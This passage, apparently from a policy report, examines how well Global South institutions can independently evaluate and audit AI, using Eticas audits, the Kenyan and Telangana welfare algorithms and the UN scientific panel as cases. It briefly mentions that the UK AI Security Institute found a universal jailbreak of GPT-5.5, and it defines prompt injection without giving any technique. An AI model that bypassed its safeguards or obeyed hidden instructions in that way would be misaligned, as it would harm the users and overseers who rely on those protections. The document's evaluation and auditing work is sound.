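The framework draws on earlier work about people who take part in a process without controlling it. In a 2022 paper on AI governance, Png described a "paradox of participation", in which institutions formally include people from the Global South but leave them out of decisions about priorities and how resources are allocated. Adan and colleagues see the same pattern in evaluation, so they record credit separately from independence. A Kenyan expert, for example, can be a named co-author of a report and still have had no say in which harms it covers.

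Whittaker's 2021 essay on researchers' dependence on the technology industry explains how infrastructure might affect findings. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, researchers who need a company's infrastructure have a reason to avoid results that could jeopardise their future access. The company does not have to censor or threaten anyone. A team that needs OpenAI's credits for its next benchmark might choose an easier test or word a bad result more carefully, and nobody outside the team would know.

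AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluation, deals with more direct forms of influence. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, an American nonprofit, founded and chairs the forum. Staff at METR, which evaluates frontier models, also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Besides setting conditions on access, time and computing power, the standard requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. It applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues ask the earlier question of whether a given evaluator could obtain such conditions at all and keep them.

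Critics think AEF-1 is too weak even for the organisations that wrote it. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) notes that the checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer, but not whether they recently did or are about to. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. Many scientific journals, by contrast, ask about the past few years. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address the mechanism Whittaker describes, in which developers can influence evaluators through the prospect of future access. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes close financial and staffing ties between the forum's twelve member organisations, the AI industry and a few charitable funders.

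The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, it asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control and that no payment depend on what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control by the developer over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. Control is therefore a problem for well-funded American evaluators too. This supports Adan and colleagues' claim that independence depends on the arrangement and not only on the evaluator, but it also means that an African team could solve every regional problem they describe and still lack enough control over its work.

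### How much the cases prove

The main finding is weaker than it looks because it follows from the definitions. Adan and colleagues concede that the link between independence and infrastructure authority is partly true by definition, but say the cases also show that design authority alone never got a project above "partial". Yet they define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that others can withdraw. Any project that designs its own test and runs it on a provider's credits will therefore be rated "partial", so adding a thirteenth case could not have contradicted the finding.

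To test whether dependence affects the work itself, a study could compare how harshly teams with and without a developer's credits judge that developer's models, or count how often providers refuse to renew access after a critical result. The twelve cases contain no such evidence. The Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench teams all published independently, and Adan and colleagues report no instance of a provider blocking a result or withdrawing credits. This does not refute Whittaker, since researchers who censor themselves leave no record of it, but it means that the harm from dependence is still a plausible risk that the study has not measured.

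The coding also seems inconsistent. Under the stated rule, credits from a provider count as partial infrastructure authority, and Lelapa's Microsoft credits are coded that way. But AfroBench and Uhura, which also ran on credits, are coded as external. The difference may be that they needed access to closed models, while Lelapa tested a small model of its own, but the rule does not mention this. Applied literally, the rule would move AfroBench, Uhura and probably IrokoBench into constrained independence. Dependent innovation would then contain only the two projects that ran no models.

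Grants raise a similar difficulty. There is good reason to treat them differently from a developer's credits, since a foundation is not the company under test and usually cannot take back money halfway through a project if it dislikes the results. But grants end, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. Since Adan and colleagues count the ability to continue as part of independence, Sunbird's high rating describes only one completed study. If they had coded grants as partial, SAfriSenti, which relied on volunteers, would be the only project left with both kinds of authority.

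Another reason for caution about the two high ratings is that freedom from suppliers differs from the independence a regulator needs when it checks a company's claims. Sunbird and SAfriSenti have that freedom, but both worked with existing models they could adapt themselves, and neither had to examine a closed model whose developer might object to the results. The three benchmarks with partial ratings came much closer to a regulator's job because they tested other companies' closed models. However, Uhura's co-authors included several OpenAI employees. AEF-1's checklist would flag this, while the PAAI ratings give Uhura the same "partial" as AfroBench.

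The sample is also small and includes only projects with public records. Four of the twelve had leaders outside Africa, and two are Kenya's parts in joint exercises. The lack of a record of Kenya running models may mean only that nobody wrote it down. There is also no comparison group of universities elsewhere. None of the eight rated projects documents all of AEF-1's conditions, but Adan and colleagues acknowledge that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A department in Lisbon that tests GPT-4o on free credits would also be classified as dependent innovation. Adan and colleagues plan to study evaluators in rich countries next, which should show how much of the pattern is specific to Africa.

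Finally, "infrastructure authority" combines four things that different people may hold. The Rwandan health worker study, which came out too late for the sample, would be hard to classify because a Rwandan government body controls the full dataset while companies abroad control four of the five models. A single code would hide the difference between Rwanda's strong position on data and its weak position on model access, which call for different negotiations.

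### What money can and cannot change

These problems weaken the evidence from the twelve projects more than they weaken the argument. A contributor who cannot choose which harms to test for, run the model or repeat the test still lacks the capacity to evaluate AI, even if listed as an author.

But the resource view can answer part of it. Model access for AfroBench cost about $6,200. A university that paid this itself would no longer depend on a provider's generosity, although it would still have to accept the provider's terms of use. Buying a graphics card for an Egyptian imaging centre would be cheaper still. Money that evaluators can spend as they choose is a form of control, which is why Adan and colleagues ask for multi-year funding and dedicated computing power as well as a say in priorities. The two views differ most over aid that comes with decisions someone else has made, such as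 credits for one company's models or a place in a study that has already been designed.

Evaluators cannot buy every kind of control they need. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around them in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not properly test the final version to check. It had the staff and the computing power, but OpenAI still controlled what the institute could verify.

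## Third view: nobody requires or pays for audits

A ministry that buys software to rank welfare claims has an advantage over the British institute because, as the customer, it can refuse to sign the contract until somebody independent has tested the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that hardly anyone in the Global South demands such tests, and that this explains the shortage of auditors better than a lack of computers or skills does.

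Proponents of this view argue that auditors need regular paid work to train staff and stay in business, and that they get it only where somebody with leverage, such as a regulator or a lender, insists on an audit and provides the money. In Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia, they find nobody with a duty to do either. They conclude that funded demand must come before capacity. If a government trained fifty auditors tomorrow, most would soon take other jobs because nobody would hire them to do audits. Proponents want the development banks and foundations that fund much of the AI in these regions to make independent evaluation a condition of their money.

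This view is mainly about deployed systems. Unlike the resource view, it predicts that free computing power and training courses will have little lasting effect unless paid work follows.

Requirements have expanded other activities in the past. In 2005, medical journal editors made registration a condition of publishing a clinical trial, and registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov tripled within two years. American securities law of the 1930s greatly enlarged the financial audit profession. Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate its effect when they say it created the modern industry almost from nothing, since New York had licensed public accountants since 1896. Registering a trial is far easier than auditing an algorithm, and the securities law built on an existing profession, so neither precedent shows how quickly demand would produce auditors in a country that has almost none.

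### Fewer than twenty in ten years

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count second-party audits, in which an outside auditor works under contract to somebody involved with the system, and third-party audits, in which the auditor has no such contract. They count only work on specific systems and leave out journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and surveys of how ready a country is for AI.

They found fewer than twenty audits and assessments published in ten years across all the regions they cover, or ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. By contrast, a 2024 study by Smart documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

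They list audits of several kinds. A University of Buenos Aires laboratory reconstructed a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in Salta, Argentina, from its published method, and found contaminated training data. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered experts to examine a facial recognition system that the law restricted to a list of fugitives. The experts found that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people not on the list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional. In India, three academic teams tested commercial face and speech recognition services on Indian users and found that the services performed much worse than on Western benchmarks.

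The total is hard to reproduce. The paper names eight audits, two of them unpublished, and mentions five looser bodies of work. Adding those five to the six published audits gives eleven. But one of the five is the work of GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory that has assessed more than a dozen public systems, and another covers thirteen systems that Eticas assessed. Counting each system separately would give more than thirty. The paper does not specify which databases or languages the search covered, and it may well have missed reports in Portuguese, Hindi or Indonesian.

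The "fewer than twenty" audits also span several regions, while the 234 algorithms are all from Latin America. For that region alone, the paper names three published audits, one of which covers a private company's product. Some of the 234 algorithms may no longer be in use, since the researchers who listed them could rarely find out. The count is imprecise, but even if the true number of published audits were five times as high, more than nine in ten of the listed algorithms would have none.

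The paper gives less evidence of how much auditing takes place. Companies test their own products, consultants write confidential reports, and governments may commission reviews that outsiders never see. Eticas, whose nonprofit arm published the paper, has done several hundred audits and assessments worldwide.

The comparison with Britain needs similar care, because the British figure counts firms and the figure for the Global South counts published audits. A UK government study from 2024 identified 524 firms that sell AI assurance, meaning goods and services for checking whether AI is trustworthy, and 84 of them specialised in it. The industry employed more than 12,500 people and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not say how many audits the British firms have published.

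Much assurance work is not auditing in the paper's sense. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures and documents, not how any particular system behaves. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described practitioners of algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. Britain clearly has far more people it could call on, but the figures do not show what share of its deployed systems those people have examined.

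### The child-welfare audit that nobody published

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that scored 3.9 million children in a country in the south of South America, which it cannot name because of confidentiality obligations. Eticas did the audit for the ministry responsible for family policy, at the prompting of the international institution that had funded the system. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report.

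The model combined 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Every month it listed the children whom local childhood offices in pilot areas should look at first. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but nobody records that directly. The developers tested five substitutes and chose entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, for example because it is full or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore flagged children who resembled the agency's past cases.

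The model's headline score was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. This means that, given a random child who was separated and a random child who was not, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94% of the time. But a caseworker needs to know how many alerts are right and how many children the model misses, and those numbers depend on how common separation is and where the alert threshold is set.

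About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated from their families, and the model detected 73% of them at the threshold in use. It suggested alerts for children in the 95th percentile of risk, which implies that it flagged about 5% of children. For 100,000 children, these rates give the following result.

| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
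| **Not flagged** | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| **Total** | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the alerts are right, and the model misses 81 of the 300 children. A caseworker who had heard that the model was "94% accurate" could wrongly assume that a flagged family is almost certainly in crisis and that an unflagged child is safe.

The model still has some use, because a flagged child is about fifteen times as likely as the average child to be separated. If an alert leads to a friendly visit and an offer of help, 4,781 unnecessary visits may be acceptable, and some of those families may need the help anyway. The same error rate is much harder to defend if an alert leads to an investigation that could take children away.

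The audit also found large differences between groups. The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, but the model still predicted higher risk for indigenous children, and the missing variable made this difference hard to monitor. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction. The auditors suspected this was because many migrant children lack a national identity number and so are poorly represented in the records. The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which led Eticas to conclude that the model in practice detected poverty.

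The developers had also excluded from training and testing 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, but the system still scored them every month.

Eticas recommended telling caseworkers what the model really predicts and how many cases it misses, recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, and using explicit rules for very rare warning signs. It does not know whether the ministry did any of this. Nobody else can check the audit, because the only public account is Eticas's own summary, which doesn't name the ministry and so leaves it unable to reply. In this case someone with leverage asked for an audit, and Eticas got broad access to the data. Families and caseworkers still learned nothing from it, so paid audits have to come with a duty to publish. Eticas's audit of a national job-matching system with more than 25,000 registered job seekers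 ended the same way.

### Robot Laura in Brazil

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. Its developer volunteered for an audit, which Eticas carried out under a responsible AI initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank. The bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) gives the full results, including the raw counts.

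Laura uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs over 24 hours, along with age, sex, ward, room and length of stay, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The developer trained the general model on about 121,000 stays in six Brazilian hospitals. Each hospital's doctors choose the score above which a patient counts as high risk. At the hospital in the audit, that score was 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1.

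The auditors received 2,874 records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. They removed seven patients under 18 because there were too few to analyse. They then compared Laura's predictions with what happened to the remaining patients.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Predicted deaths | Correct predictions | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 1 (5%) |
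| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 1 (8%) |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 102 | 58 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 114 | 48 (42%) | 4 (8%) |
| Men 60 and over | 807 | 155 | 290 | 146 (50%) | 9 (6%) |
| Women 60 and over | 698 | 122 | 256 | 116 (45%) | 6 (5%) |

Laura predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, but missed only 23 of 421, or roughly 5% of deaths among men and 6% among women. That trade-off is defensible for a warning system, because a nurse can check on a patient who turns out to be fine. Some predictions counted as wrong may have been successes, if staff responded to the warning and saved the patient.

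Eticas recommended warning hospital staff that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeat this in their paper. The counts do not support that claim well, because the higher miss rate for these women comes from one missed death out of twelve, compared with one out of twenty among men of the same age.

The auditors also pointed to the low share of predicted deaths that were correct for younger women, 39% against 68% for men. But a low share means many false alarms, which suggests that Laura overestimated these women's risk rather than underestimating it. It predicted 28 deaths among them when 12 occurred, and 28 among the men when 20 occurred. False alarms are also harder to avoid in a group in which fewer patients die. They could still do harm if nurses learned to take warnings about young women less seriously, but that is a different problem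 from underestimated risk and needs a different warning. The figures for women aged 40 to 59 are somewhat better evidence that Laura misses more women. They show four missed deaths out of 52, against two out of 60 for men, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Readers can find this weakness only because the bank published the numbers. In the child-welfare case, they have to take the auditor's word. This is a good argument for publication. Auditors have as much reason to want it as the public does, because their methods will improve faster if others can correct them.

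Eticas and the bank had agreed on a narrow scope for the audit. It tested for differences by sex and age, and the records Eticas received did not include race or income. The pandemic also limited fieldwork. Eticas also recommended improving the model's calibration around the cut-off, publishing a plain description of its purpose and error rates, and training staff in data protection. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the audit informed the developer and a regional policy programme, but they do not report which changes followed.

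### Thirteen assessments and no reward

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas worked with FAIR Forward, an initiative of the German development agency GIZ, to assess thirteen AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. They included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a model that estimates coffee yields from photographs in Uganda and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. The assessments covered bias, privacy, reliability, governance and security. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the assessments light-touch and do not count them as audits.

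The developers cooperated by sharing documents, code, training data and models, and by going through them with the assessors and local experts. Most systems were at an early stage, so many of the problems were easy to fix. The coffee project, for instance, needed a better balance of men and women in its training data and had to anonymise farmers' records before releasing any. A farming advice service in Kenya and India had checked its answers carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model reads. It was also unclear who would be responsible if a farmer received bad advice, because several organisations supplied the data, the models and the service.

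Galdon Clavell and Magaard found "goodwill but nothing to reward it". A team that carried out every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage in bidding for public contracts and no better access to funding. This is probably the most useful part of their argument, because it explains why even willing developers might not seek an assessment. It would be more convincing if they had reported how many recommendations the teams carried out. If most teams made the changes anyway, the missing reward would matter less than they think. All thirteen projects also had GIZ's support, which made their cooperation easier to get than that of a company with no such backer.

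Voluntary assessment is rare among large companies too. The World Benchmarking Alliance examined 200 influential digital technology companies and found that none provided evidence of comprehensive human rights impact assessments covering their AI systems.

### What the law requires

Many rich countries also lack the requirement, which weakens the case that its absence explains the difference between rich and poor countries. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), only 14 of 36 member countries (39%) require a risk assessment before a public body deploys an AI system. Eleven conduct audits after deployment, and six have an open register of the algorithms their governments use. The figures cover 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey.

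Even the 39% overstates the demand for independent auditors, because a department can often do a risk assessment itself. In Canada, federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy an automated decision system, and publish the results. Outsiders can examine those results, but the requirement does not oblige anyone to hire them. The numbers should rise as the European Union's AI Act takes effect, although most of its provisions did not yet apply in early 2026. Since the survey, Australia has also begun to require impact assessments for certain government uses of AI.

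For the rest of the world, the best comparison is the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance's press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, summarises the results. Only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the worst result on any indicator. The index also records which topics each country's laws and policies cover. In the Global South, 78% of these entries are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. In the 39 African countries surveyed, only 21% of 170 entries are legally enforceable.

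The press release gives no separate figure for a duty to audit. But disclosure usually has to come first, since an auditor cannot ask to examine a system that nobody has admitted using. Rich countries have more binding rules, which fits the third view, but the difference is one of degree. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that rich countries can rely on other layers of scrutiny. That is plausible, but if so, a missing audit requirement can explain only part of the gap.

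A legal duty does not guarantee audits either. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues that found fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published one. They also object that the law requires broad averages, so a system can pass while treating a particular group badly.

### Telangana and Kenya

In the Indian state of Telangana, a system called Samagra Vedika links government records to decide who qualifies for welfare. Names and addresses vary between databases, so software estimates whether two records belong to the same person. If it wrongly links a poor family to somebody else's car, the family may lose its benefits. An Al Jazeera investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, described a woman who could not get subsidised food because the system wrongly listed her family as owning a car.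 A senior Telangana official replied that the system was transparent and accountable and had replaced one that was open to corruption.

Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit the system. Public agencies had refused requests for information, saying the software belonged to a private company, Posidex. Amnesty International and independent researchers then planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general product on which the system is based, and feed it invented records to see which ones it matched. The price was too high, so Amnesty International published its method and human rights concerns without test results. It notes that almost all successful outside audits have been of technology that the public agency had built or owned.

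Amnesty International wanted an audit and had people ready to do it, but that demand was not enough. Galdon Clavell and Magaard can answer that they mean demand from somebody with leverage, such as the state government, which as the customer could have made access for auditors a condition of the contract. One of the thirteen GIZ assessments supports this answer, because the developers of a crop-mapping system in the same state opened their work to the assessors. But the answer brings the third view close to the second, because the customer's demand adds control over access.

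Kenya's Social Health Authority uses a model to predict each household's income from answers to questions about things like its roof and toilet, then charges a percentage of that income for health insurance. Journalists requested the training data and the details of the questions, and the authority released them under pressure from the Ombudsman, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The journalists then built a copy of the model and tested it, and academics at three universities reviewed the work. In the tests, the model overcharged the poorest households and undercharged the richest. More than half of poor households appeared to pay too much, according to iAfrica. The authority maintains that the model is equitable and protects people on low incomes (Nyambura, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare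 premiums*, 2026).

Galdon Clavell and Magaard claim that sub-Saharan Africa has no published audit. This investigation would be a counterexample if they did not exclude journalism. It comes close to meeting their own definition of an audit, because it examined one deployed system, documented its findings and had outside reviewers. No law required it. To carry it out, the journalists needed a right to information, an Ombudsman willing to press for it, and the skill to rebuild a model.

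Consultants had also warned the Kenyan government that the income model was essentially unfixable, but it launched the system anyway, according to Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues. Nothing forced the government to publish the evaluation or act on it.

### How far the evidence goes

Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a clear interest in the conclusion. Eticas sells audits, and funders who followed their advice would buy more of them. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The paper discloses both facts. It also relies heavily on Eticas's own work, including three of the eight audits it names and all thirteen GIZ assessments. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say they use their own cases because so few others exist. That is a fair reason, but the result is still one company's account of its own market.

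Their cases show that paid demand can produce audits, but not that it produces local auditors, because in each case the funder brought in Eticas. A Brazilian hospital group that had to commission an audit next year might hire a British firm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard see this danger and say that evaluation capacity must be built in the regions where the systems run. A better test of their theory would compare how many local auditors countries had before they introduced an audit requirement and a few years after.

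Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say that the engagements were cheap, but they publish no budgets and attribute the low cost partly to Eticas's long experience. A new team in Accra could reuse the published method, but it would still need time to learn where systems usually fail. The practitioners Dias interviewed mention weak market incentives and gaps in regulation, but also a lack of time, skills, infrastructure and political will. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe limited state capacity as the hardest constraint they face. An audit is of little use if the ministry that receives it has no staff to fix the system.

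Demand and training therefore have to grow together. A government that required audits of every public system at once would probably buy most of them from abroad or get superficial reports. It could start with the few systems used to decide who receives welfare or medical care, require their contracts to provide for auditor access and publication of the findings, and pay local auditors to work alongside experienced ones.

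## Fourth view: assess together and share the findings

People who hold the fourth view want countries to assess together what new models can do, and to share the findings. A new American model has much the same abilities wherever people use it, so each government does not have to find out alone whether it could help criminals attack a power grid. Producing a good assessment and sharing it with 193 governments costs little more than producing it for one. Each government still has to audit its own welfare software, because no other country runs the same system on the same records.

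The case is strongest for small states. A ministry with two people working on AI cannot keep up with the research, so it depends on what developers, consultants and larger governments choose to tell it. If an independent body assesses the evidence and gives everyone the same report at the same time, the ministry can check those claims and argue from the same facts as the United States or China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this argument for the UN Panel, saying it would let all states engage "on an equal footing" (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*).

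Supporters want shared assessment to complement national capacity. The UN Panel itself says that closing the gaps it describes will take sustained investment in states' ability to shape, evaluate and deploy AI. On this view, a shared assessment gives governments findings to act on during the years it takes to train their own evaluators.

### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two main assessments, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there backed a report on the science of AI safety, with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as its chair. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage them.

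Bengio leads a team of researchers who write the report from published work. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated experts to advise the team, and more than 100 experts took part. The British government provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. The report comes out roughly once a year and makes no policy recommendations.

### How the UN Panel works

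The UN Panel covers a wider subject and has a more political origin. A temporary UN advisory body proposed it in 2024, and the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel must publish an annual report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may add shorter thematic briefs. Its mandate excludes military AI. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all states where the Panel presents its report. Neither body can make or enforce rules.

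An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality, and gave some weight to governments' nominations. The members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

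The General Assembly appointed all 40 Panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the debate. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour,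 as did Russia and China.

The United States objected to the Panel as an institution, though two Americans sit on it. The objection still matters for evaluation because the Panel cannot compel anyone to hand over data, and most of the leading developers are American companies.

The members first met in March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio described the drafting to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members chose among seven working groups on subjects such as economics, human rights and security. Anyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group made urgent decisions. Three people from the United Nations University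 helped draft and edit, and answered to the Panel on content.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, but the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder, supplied money or help in kind. The secretariat says the Panel could not have done its work without this support. Bengio asked states for further contributions so that members could keep meeting in person.

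At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. A government can therefore treat the report's warnings as fairly cautious. It should be more careful about what the report leaves out, because the members may have omitted a risk they could not agree about in time.

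### What the Panel says about testing AI

In its July report, the UN Panel treats the ability to test AI as part of a country's influence over it. The panel warns that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing the chance to help develop important technologies, shape international standards and keep their skilled people. It cites a UN trade and development study which found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were taking no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The panel lists national and regional AI safety institutes and temporary postings of technical staff to regulators among the measures that might help.

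The report also says that evaluators need to test the deployed system as well as the model. After release, they need to keep monitoring how it behaves, for instance through incident reports and anonymised records of use. The Panel notes that no common standard yet exists for analysing such records without exposing users' private data, and that developers can see little or nothing of how people use open-weight models after downloading them.

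Governments usually measure AI capacity by counting investments, training programmes and institutions. The Panel objects that these counts don't show whether people are gaining skills or whether the surrounding institutions support their work. For example, a country could open a safety institute and send 200 officials on a course but still be unable to test a chatbot.

The Panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building is best known for its claim that countries can build AI capacity without developing frontier models. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the argument that countries can choose a route that fits their needs and resources, and that AI built for specific tasks in health and agriculture has already brought documented benefits. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel says a country can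 use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. In each case the results depend on the country's data, computing power, skills, working practices and institutions.

This is a sensible answer for a government that thinks it must spend billions on a national chatbot, but it is less useful to one that wants to know whether AI is safe. A country can decide not to build a frontier model, but it has much less control over whether its citizens use one or whether criminals abroad use one against its banks. Xinhua reports that the Panel wants effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment. Somebody has to check them, and a country that has specialised in crop models will probably have to rely on others to do it.

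The brief is more useful on local evaluation. It says that data and the arrangements for governing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. Test sets such as Rwanda's are a good example. According to the brief, test sets made with native speakers let a country see how a system performs for its own population. The brief also treats computing power, models and numbers of people trained as incomplete measures of capacity, so the Panel is closer to the broad version of the resource view than to the version that is mainly about chips.

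### The reception in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* from CADE, a civil society project. Far more governments attended than take part in the International Network's tests, and this breadth is the UN's main advantage.

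Delegates largely accepted the Panel's diagnosis. According to a United Nations transcript, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, repeated the Panel's conclusion that closing the gaps requires investment in states' capacity. The co-chairs of the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed a similar point among the areas of emerging agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* states that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone". The co-chairs' summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, but these calls do not themselves provide funding for evaluators.

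*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how priorities differed. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part at working level and talked mainly about adoption and economic growth.

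Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met on 23 July to discuss the summer's summits disagreed about Geneva. Some saw the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others thought the talks had been abstract and the way forward unclear. The experts also noted that the Panel's members serve until February 2029 but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in May 2027. Unless states extend the Dialogue, it will end before the Panel's later reports are published.

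Many developing countries had hoped the report would include recommendations they could act on, and at the June briefing Uruguay asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, their main negotiating bloc, whether it would. The Panel deliberately made no recommendations, which Bengio argued at the launch would politicise it and damage its ability to present evidence. He gave the same answer when a journalist asked why the report had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release. Making no recommendations probably protects the Panel's credibility, but it leaves the most important question about shared evaluation to the Dialogue, which has one meeting left.

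### Balancing governments and scientists

Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a body like the UN panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that each can undermine the other. Governments trust an institution that responds to their priorities and reflects their circumstances, and they ignore its science if they have too little involvement. But too much government involvement makes the science less credible, because scientists need the freedom to publish findings that governments dislike.

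Developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a larger say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the Panel. Because states could not agree on detailed rules, they passed a vague resolution and left the Panel to write its own procedures. At the February vote, the British representative asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to make those procedures public.

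Almost everyone wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The EU asked in June how the Panel manages such conflicts of interest in practice. Disclosure helps readers judge a member's views, though it does not remove the conflict. The four also know things about frontier models that outsiders cannot easily learn, and the Panel would lose that knowledge if it excluded them. It could reduce the problem by publishing who drafted each section.

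States also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies, because the agencies compete for mandates and donors' money. Oweke writes that governments preferred to draw on several agencies for the secretariat rather than give it to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. So far the safeguard is the rule that the UN does not direct the scientific work.

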